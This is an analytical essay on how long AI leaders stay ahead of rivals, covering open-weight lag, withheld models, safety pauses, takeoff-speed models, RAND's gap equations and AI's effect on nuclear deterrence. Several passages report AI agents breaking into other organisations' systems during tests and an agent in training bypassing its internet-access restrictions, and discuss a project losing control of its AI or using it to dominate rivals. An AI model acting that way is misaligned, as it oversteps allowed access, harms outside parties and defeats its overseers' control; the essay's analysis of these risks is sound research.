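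The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 ECI points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, which was below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier and the 158.2 that GPT-5.5 scored when it was released three days after K2.6. A lag of six or seven months also fits better with the seven-month average for Chinese models, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

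Even that estimate of how far open models lag may be too short. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may arise because outside companies often host the open models for private tests and may run them badly.

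AISI's tests are harder to prepare for, but they cover only one field. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that require different levels of expertise, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. A run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

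The lag on these tasks had narrowed since 2025, but AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the latest frontier models as quickly as they matched earlier ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag does not suggest that the lag is still shrinking, although it is based on different tests.

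All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is the age of the leading model that a follower matches today. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to match today's leader. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and an open-weight model could take much longer than 3.4 months to match it. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, by the measure in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

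### How long anyone stays in front

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 had held first place on the ECI for about a year, longer than any other model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed in first place for about seven weeks, and o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

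A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because it can release a better model before a rival does. On Epoch AI's list of frontier reasoning models, OpenAI took the lead with o1-mini in September 2024, followed by o1 in December, and Google took over with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led among these models for about six and a half months, but no company has repeated the year-long lead that GPT-4 held.

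The ECI also excludes models that companies withhold, as Epoch AI points out. This could matter more as AI takes over research, which Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts will happen almost entirely out of public view. If a company used a much better model internally and sold only a slightly better one, the lag between public models would stay at a few months while the real lag grew.

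Tests can also become too easy to show how far ahead the leader is. If the leader answers 98 per cent correctly and a follower 95 per cent, they look almost equal, even if the leader could solve much harder problems than the test contains. The top score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so the test may soon be of little use for comparing the best models.

A rival can also stay a steady distance behind the leader without being able to overtake it. Distillation copies abilities that another developer's model already has, so a rival that relies on it must find its own improvements to get ahead. Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has been American, even though Chinese companies have never been more than 14 months behind. The lag therefore measures how long a leader's advantage lasts, but it is weak evidence of who could replace the leader.

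### Keeping a model off the market

A leader that releases its model earns revenue but exposes the model to copying. The revenue it would lose by waiting depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month until a rival matches it, which takes four months. If rivals can match it only by studying or distilling it, the four months begin on the day of release, so the company could use the model privately for three months and still earn $2 billion afterwards. But if rivals are already working out the same method independently, the four months pass whether or not the company releases the model, and keeping it private for the first three would cost $1.5 billion.

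The three leading companies probably don't need each other's releases to keep up. They bring out similar models within weeks of each other, which is too fast for one to learn another's method and train a new model with it. Companies that rely heavily on distillation are more likely to need those releases. Withholding a model therefore protects a leader better against distant followers than against its closest rivals.

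Anthropic probably lost a great deal of early revenue by delaying the release of Claude. After training the first version, it decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the publicly available ones had narrowed. Even so, by November 2026 its revenue was higher than OpenAI's.

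Withholding every model for years would be harder, because a company that sells nothing has less money for its next model than rivals that sell theirs. Investors may cover the difference for a while, as they have covered AI companies' losses so far. But if AI made the rest of the economy grow very quickly, the sums needed would soon exceed what the original investors could afford. A government could keep a secret project going for longer, since it could tax the companies that were getting rich from AI.

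A company can also sell access to a model while hiding how it works, much as Google sells advertising beside its search results without revealing how it ranks them. AI companies already hide much of their models' reasoning to make distillation less useful. Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the company as saying that requests related to distillation, hacking or dangerous biology and chemistry would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would be told. But the launch announcement left out another safeguard, described in the system card, for requests related to developing frontier language models.

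Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. After complaints, it apologised for making some safeguards invisible and promised that users would see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A leading developer could similarly sell its model to everyone but send competitors' AI research requests to a weaker one. This would be difficult to do precisely because much AI research looks like ordinary programming, and customers who received the weaker model by mistake might switch to another provider.

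### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction gave those organisations time to repair their systems before similar abilities became widely available. Anthropic's own staff could still use the model for research, so the company gave up income from the general public but kept whatever advantage the model gave it in building the next one.

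The restriction did little to hold back OpenAI. On 23 April, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, the other model that AISI singled out for its jump in cyber ability. OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos Preview in that time, so it must have made most of the advance itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, about two months after Mythos Preview.

OpenAI restricted less of GPT-6 Astra. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company released the model to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI could therefore sell almost everything else the model does, but a rival could also copy its programming or mathematics skills from the public version. One of the two Chinese models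 that The Information linked to Astra was a DeepSeek model with 1017 in its name. If that stands for 17 October, DeepSeek released it about six weeks after Astra's launch.

### Spending a lead on caution

A company that is ahead can also use its lead to slow down and make its systems safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins.

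How much a team minds losing is its *enmity*, e. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can win only by keeping its own precautions below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. The follower will try to win if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can afford precautions of at most

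s = Δ/e

or full precautions if Δ/e is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent, and if it is 0.2, the leader can take full precautions. A longer lead therefore makes the winner safer, but so does a rival that would not mind losing very much.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. This suggests that public rankings may not make the race safer. However, their model has only one winner, and teams earn nothing before the race ends. Real AI companies keep selling after a rival overtakes them, and some customers will pay for a safer product, so the companies have less reason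 to abandon precautions than the teams in the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a version in force since February dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to public rankings, no company had such a lead in November 2026, so the policy would rarely have required a pause.

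Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026 after AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

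OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was pausing all other training and testing with tools "for our most capable models". OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

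These pauses had no obvious lasting effect on the companies' ranking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eight weeks after the September incident and, by Parekh's ratings, was level with Anthropic in late November. But nobody knows how far ahead OpenAI might have been without the pauses. Anthropic slowed some of its own work at about the time of OpenAI's first pause, which would have reduced any disadvantage to OpenAI, and it is unclear how much of OpenAI's research continued during the pauses.

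How much of its lead a project loses by pausing also depends on its rivals, and it loses the most to those that do not need to copy it. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and pauses for two months. A rival that makes all its own discoveries cuts the lead to one month. A rival that gets half its progress from copying the leader may advance only half as far once there is nothing new to copy, which leaves a lead of two months.

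## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's current capability four months later. If capability doubles every d months, on a scale where doubling is meaningful, the leader is 2^(4/d) times as capable as the follower.

| Time capability takes to double | Leader's capability, relative to a follower four months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times |
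| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

The middle row is close to the present, since METR's time horizon doubles about every 131 days. If the leader's agents can complete eight-hour tasks, the agents of a follower four months behind can complete four-hour ones. If capability doubled every month and the follower were still four months behind, its agents could complete only half-hour tasks.

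Suppose the leader is twice as capable as the follower when it automates its research and begins to double its capability every month. The follower continues at the old pace and reaches the same point four months later. During those four months, when only the leader has sped up, the leader doubles four times and the follower once, so the ratio of their capabilities rises from 2 to 16. After that both double every month, and the ratio stays at 16.

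This assumes that faster research does not shorten the lag, but it probably does. Suppose the follower needs two months to work out the leader's methods and two more to train a model with them. If research becomes four times as fast and training takes as long as before, the lag falls from four months to two and a half. If capability now doubles every month instead of every four, the leader is 5.7 times as capable as the follower. If training also becomes four times as fast, the lag falls to one month and the ratio is 2, the same as before the speedup. A follower that starts a given number of months behind therefore falls further behind in capability only if the things it has to wait for, such as training runs and chip deliveries, speed up less than progress does.

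### Comparing the lag with the length of takeoff

Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*. He looked at earlier races between states and concluded that the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The gap was four months for the first satellites, for example, and four years for the atomic bomb. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For a takeoff of months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

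The size of the lead depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose capability doubles ten times during takeoff, making a system about a thousand times as capable, and the follower is four months behind the leader. If takeoff lasts two years, the follower is 20 months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes, and the leader is about three times as capable as the follower. If takeoff lasts four months, the follower is only about to begin when the leader finishes, and the leader is about a thousand times as capable.

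In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would tend to give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect it. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. A project with a $1 billion budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He did allow that what is valuable could change abruptly. If AI research ability went from a small part of the economy to nearly all that mattered, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90 per cent. He thought this was not too likely, because other people would have to fail to see it coming.

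Grace added that before crossover, most of a project's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as quickly. *Superintelligence 6* raises a related doubt about how a project would reach crossover. Bostrom expected interest in a promising project to make it grow, but many projects attract more money and staff without producing anywhere near as much of what they need as the whole world does.

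### Hoarding ideas during a slow takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have dominated the world. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times.

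He described a simple model of how a project might get that far ahead. Each project either publishes each discovery or keeps it secret, and it can use its own secrets along with everything that anyone has published. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if all the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also makes research faster, the leader's stock of secrets grows faster than any other project's.

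Secrets do leak, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. His example was the Soviet atomic bomb, which took four years despite successful spying. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought a single company could keep its secrets much more easily than a national economy could.

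Christiano's main objection was that a project that hoards its technology gives up income it could spend on further progress. Suppose a hoarder's algorithms are twice as efficient as its rival's, both start with equal computing power, and capability depends on the product of the two. The hoarder relies on investors' money and expands its computing power by 50 per cent a year, while the rival sells its technology and expands 2.6-fold. If the hoarder's algorithms stay twice as efficient, it loses its advantage in about 15 months. Christiano added that if the hoarder's secrets made it vastly more productive than everyone else, it could take over markets through ordinary sales.

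Kokotajlo replied that this was true only in the long run, since investors or a government could pay for the secrecy in the meantime. He also doubted that the other projects could defeat a hoarder by joining forces. They would have to stop the hoarder from using their discoveries, and a coalition covering much of the world would include many people who might leak or sell secrets, while the leader would have far fewer people to watch. Christiano saw no reason to think protection from spies would be worth more than the gains from trade, since companies today rarely find that it is.

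Another participant pointed out that 30 years was a figure for large countries. A project spending $1 billion a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double in size about 17 times to match the rest. Most of the explanation would then be about how the project grew that much, before its lead over similar projects had much effect. Kokotajlo agreed that the required lead depends on the size of the project.

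He later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that his main mistake, which none of these objections identified, was confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 120 secret ideas. If its rival gains ten ideas a month, the leader is a year ahead. When research everywhere becomes 12 times as fast, the rival gains 120 ideas a month, and the same secrets put the leader only one month ahead. The leader would need 1,440 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

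Whether a project can build up a lead depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the delay shrinks a great deal. He concluded that a project responsible for only a small share of general progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead through a slow takeoff.

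A commenter asked whether the advantage in ideas might matter more than the delay, and Kokotajlo thought it might. But the relative advantage can shrink. With 1,000 public ideas and 120 secret ones, the leader has 12 per cent more ideas than a rival that has only the public ones. Once there are 10,000 public ideas, the same 120 secret ideas give it only 1.2 per cent more. Keeping ideas secret works for a project that makes most of the field's discoveries itself. After the review, Kokotajlo thought that a corporation with about 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage.

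### RAND's three equations

Kokotajlo's model includes only ideas, while the RAND model that Tobias Sytsma published in February 2026 also includes customers, factories and chips. It describes a leading and a following economic bloc in a world where AI can do any work that people can. Three quantities measure the leader's advantage: x for the quality of its technology, z for how widely it uses AI in its economy, and h for its hardware. Each is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The Greek letters below have different meanings than in the Jones model.

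The first equation gives the yearly change in the technology gap:

ẋ = φ + λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

The term φ is a temporary head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The coefficient λ_x determines whether the gap shrinks or grows if left alone. A negative value means the follower catches up by copying and doing its own research, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. A positive value means better AI helps the leader improve its AI so much that the gap widens by itself. The last term represents learning from use. A bloc that runs more AI gets more data and experience, but it can run only as much as its hardware allows, so the equation uses the smaller of z and h.

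The second equation describes deployment:

ż = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

ξ is another temporary head start, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. RAND assumes that λ_z is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader eventually runs out of new uses. The term with τ slows deployment when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

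The third describes hardware:

ḣ = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

ψ is again a head start, and λ_h is negative because followers build their own data centres. The new variable is y, the gap in income per person. A richer bloc can buy more hardware, and μ measures the strength of this effect.

If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z when hardware is plentiful and x + h when it is scarce. If investment responds slowly, only 70 per cent of a productivity gap appears as income at once, and the rest follows as the leader builds up its other capital. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays a growing income gap but doesn't prevent it, because the first two equations don't depend on how quickly investment responds.

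### Two ways to pull away without self-improving AI

If λ_x is positive, the leader pulls away in this model for any values of the other coefficients within RAND's ranges. This corresponds to the constant four-month lag at the start of the section. When two projects follow the same accelerating path a fixed time apart, the capability gap between them widens, and fully automated research accelerates in this way if the return to research is above 1. RAND's more original result concerns a negative λ_x, when technology spreads to the follower and the gap would close if nothing else happened.

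Take plentiful hardware first, with the head start over. The follower's catching up shrinks the technology gap by |λ_x|·x a year, and learning from use adds β·z. These balance when x is β/|λ_x| times z, so a deployment gap of 1 can support a technology gap of β/|λ_x|. In the same way, a technology gap of 1 can support a deployment gap of ρ/|λ_z|. If going once round this loop gives back more than the gap it started with, both gaps grow. That happens when (β/|λ_x|)·(ρ/|λ_z|) is greater than 1, which is the same as

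β·ρ > λ_x·λ_z

RAND describes a "development flywheel" in which wider use improves the technology, which leads to still wider use, so the leader improves faster than the follower trying to catch up.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its hardware can run, so h replaces z in the first equation. Income becomes x + h, and the hardware equation becomes ḣ = μ·x + (λ_h + μ)·h. A hardware gap of 1 supports a technology gap of β/|λ_x|, and a technology gap of 1 supports a hardware gap of μ/|λ_h + μ|. The gaps now grow if

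β·μ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ)

When hardware is scarce, the leader uses its income to buy it, runs more AI, learns from that use, and improves its technology, which raises its income again. RAND describes scarce hardware as a possible moat for this reason. A shortage slows the leader, but it also holds back a follower that has less money to get around it.

Three of RAND's examples show how the conditions work. In the "flywheel" example, the technology, deployment and hardware gaps would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, but β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. In the "stable gap" example, that rate is 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. In the "scaling wall" example, followers catch up fast and all the feedback is weak.

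| Example | Plentiful hardware: β·ρ against λ_x·λ_z | Scarce hardware: β·μ against λ_x·(λ_h + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.010 against 0.015: shrinks |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: shrinks |

The "stable gap" is stable only because hardware is scarce. If both blocs had all the chips they could use, the same coefficients would make the gap grow, and its logarithm would double about every five years. With scarce hardware the gap shrinks, but it takes about 32 years to halve, so the leader would still be well ahead after the 20 years that RAND simulates. In the flywheel, the logarithm of the gap doubles every year when hardware is plentiful and every four and a half years when it is scarce. A leader that used AI ever more widely would soon run short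 of chips, and its lead would then grow at the slower rate.

This is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek's success with R1 settled anything about the longer race. In a summary of his report, RAND's Sytsma notes that a follower can close the gap in model quality through greater efficiency and still have far less hardware and use AI much less widely. If the gaps in hardware and use reinforce each other, the gap in model quality may reopen.

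### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these coefficients, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each coefficient uniformly at random from a range. Half the runs had fast investment and half slow, and the head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. RAND then counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. From an equal start, that requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

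| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About half of the runs reached a 100-fold gap. In roughly a fifth, the coefficients implied that any gap would eventually close. In the remaining 28 per cent, they implied a growing gap, but on average the leader was only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. These runs also meet RAND's definition of a decisive economic advantage, although a follower would probably not consider so small a lead decisive.

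A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how often gaps grew. This is because, in the equations, the head start affects the size of the initial gap, while the coefficients determine whether it grows or shrinks. Even a small lead therefore grows if the feedback is strong, but a two-year lead does not if the feedback is weak.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 did so with self-improving AI (a positive λ_x), 80 by turning income into hardware, and two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap on its own because deployment has to grow quickly without running into a chip shortage. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI, though some runs took three, and about 14.5 years without it.

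RAND also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One set of policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows its research. The other, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. RAND modeled weak, medium and strong versions of each by changing several coefficients for the rest of the run.

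| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, self-improving AI | 100-fold gap avoided, no self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When medium denial did not prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by 4.9 years on average without self-improving AI, but by less than a year with it. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps caused by self-improving AI if it began early enough, compared with 11.5 per cent if it began once the gap had reached fivefold.

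RAND concludes that timing matters more than strength, but the results only partly support this. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. The feedback in these equations has the same proportional strength at every size of gap, so a policy that would reverse a small gap would eventually reverse a large one. Late policies fail more often because the leader is already closer to a hundredfold gap. Measured in logarithms, it has covered 35 per cent of the distance at a fivefold gap, against 15 per cent at a twofold gap.

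### How much weight the percentages can bear

The share of RAND's runs with extreme gaps depends on the range chosen for λ_x, so it is not the probability of an extreme gap. RAND drew λ_x from between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about 62 per cent of the runs had self-improving AI by assumption. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others. If we accept the rest of the model but give self-improving AI of this kind a 20 per cent chance, the probability of a 100-fold gap is about 20 per cent. It falls to about 5 per cent if we rule out such AI.

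The upper limit of 0.50 is shaky. RAND began with Eth and Davidson's figures, in which software efficiency doubles every six months and automated research makes progress several times faster. It then assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. The result, 0.53, is how much the gap would grow each year. In the equation, however, λ_x is multiplied by the existing gap. With a log gap of 2, which makes the leader's technology about seven times as good, the gap would therefore grow twice as fast as the original calculation implies.

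Similar choices help explain the finding that policy can do little against self-improving AI. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06. With λ_x ranging from 0 to 0.50, that makes it negative in only 12 per cent of cases, so these assumptions nearly guaranteed a low success rate. A policy that could lower λ_x by 0.3 would do much better, but the model doesn't show whether one exists. For β and ρ, which drive the flywheel, RAND acknowledges that there is no evidence and allows any value from 0 to 1.

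The equations also imply implausible growth if nothing interrupts it. They are linear in logarithms, and each time the logarithm of a gap doubles, the ratio between leader and follower is squared. In the flywheel example with plentiful hardware, a leader 1.5 times as rich as the follower would be about 2.3 times as rich after a year, 5 times after two, 26 times after three and 660 times after four. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and a stronger reason to copy it. RAND says that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer gaps would grow, and those that did would level off at some very large size, but its percentages don't account for this.

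The assumption that AI can replace human labour perfectly makes the feedback stronger, particularly at the start. RAND works out an alternative in which the two are imperfect substitutes and each further use of AI adds less while people still do much of the work. If the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is 2, feedback through deployment has about a quarter of its full strength when AI supplies a tenth as much labour as people, about half when it supplies the same amount, and over 90 per cent when it supplies a hundred times as much. At a quarter of full strength, β·ρ in the "stable gap" example falls from 0.08 to about 0.02, just below the 0.0225 needed for the lead to grow. The same two blocs could be converging while AI does a small part of the work and diverging once it does most of it, so a few years of followers catching up would be weak evidence about what happens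 later.

### A company instead of a bloc

The blocs in RAND's model are whole economies, or at least countries. The model's central comparison is between how fast a lead reinforces itself and how fast followers reduce it. That comparison also applies to companies, but the model's numbers do not.

Followers catch up much faster when they are companies in the same country. At the fastest catch-up rate RAND considers, a λ_x of −0.30, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve, whereas the leading American companies have usually matched each other within months. If the gap halves every six months, λ_x is about −1.4. With λ_x at −1.4, λ_h at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, a leader could pull away by turning income into hardware only if β were above 1.4, and RAND's range for β stops at 1. With λ_z at −0.2, the leader could pull away through the flywheel only if β·ρ exceeded 0.28, which would require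 strong learning from use. That is doubtful because the companies promise not to train on most business customers' data.

Self-improving AI is a more plausible way for a company to overcome such fast followers. The company can keep the systems that do its research private, which could slow copying while those systems speed up its own progress.

A company's income depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, whereas a bloc with more productive technology produces more whatever its rival does. The income gap between companies can therefore open and close much faster than the gap between economies, so it is a less reliable source of a lasting hardware lead.

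On the other hand, an AI company that is ahead in income can spend a far larger share of it on hardware than a country can. The highest value of μ that RAND allows corresponds to spending 10 per cent of national income on AI infrastructure, which RAND describes as a wartime mobilisation. By comparison, computing and infrastructure already make up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses. For companies, this loop could be several times stronger than in any of RAND's runs.

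But investors can break the loop by paying for the chips of a follower with lower sales, as long as they think it might catch up. If they stopped believing that, the follower would have to pay for chips out of its own income, and a gap that had been steady for years could start to widen without any change in the technology.

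## From a capability lead to power over rivals

A project whose lead keeps growing would have much better AI than its rivals, but they would still have their armies, factories and courts. To dominate its rivals, the project would have to turn its AI into weapons, industry or political influence that could overcome their defences, and do so before they had similar systems. Its leaders would also have to keep control of their AI systems throughout and, if the project belonged to a state, of that state.

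Any of these steps can fail. An AI might design an excellent missile interceptor in a week, but a factory to make thousands could take years to build, and by then a rival six months behind would have designs of its own. The interceptors might stop the missiles the rival had at the outset but fail against decoys it added later. The project could also lose control of its AI. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and agents that ran weapons could do far more damage.

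If a project has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of the four steps, its chance of getting through all four is about 24 per cent. That figure is too low if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. An AI good enough to design new weapons in weeks would probably also be good at running factories and finding weaknesses in an enemy's defences.

### Disarming a nuclear power

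A country that is losing a war can still destroy its enemy's cities if some of its nuclear weapons survive the enemy's first attack. Strategists call this a *second-strike capability*, and it limits what even a far stronger rival can demand. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AI can make one state dominant only if it removes other states' second-strike capability. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters for which Russia's leaders would risk nuclear war.

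An attacker could try to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Submarines are the hardest targets. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and send underwater drones to investigate the promising ones. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

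The attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment. If the enemy has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each, it has only a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all. To raise that to 99 per cent, it needs a 99.9 per cent chance against each one. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so if one escaped with a full load, a missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would still let 20 through.

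Missile launchers that move by road are easier to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI could search them much faster. Defenders can respond with netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster vehicles, none of which requires advanced AI.

A cyberattack on the command network may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because it could work even if the commanders were in a bunker 700 metres underground. However, an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. It can't practise sinking the enemy's whole fleet either. Lalwani asks whether an American president who heard that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and whether he would risk the country on it.

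Doubt of this kind is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) says that people often trust a new technology too much at first, and only later too little. The paper is about specific military uses of AI, such as software that detects missile launches, which developers would have to train on simulated attacks because they lack real ones. An attacker's software would have the same weakness. A leader who trusted it too much could start a nuclear war in the mistaken belief that he had an advantage.

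The political scientist James Fearon also expects deterrence to survive. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most valuable tasks, would give a state neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. He concludes that even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and turn societies against themselves.

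### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Those who think AI could overturn deterrence mostly dispute the claim that the defender can always keep up. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for submarine wakes, laser satellites would search the top 200 metres of the sea in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit to stop any missiles that survived the strike.

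Pimpale also thinks leaders would be more willing to attack. More accurate missiles can destroy their targets with much smaller warheads, so he estimates that a strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

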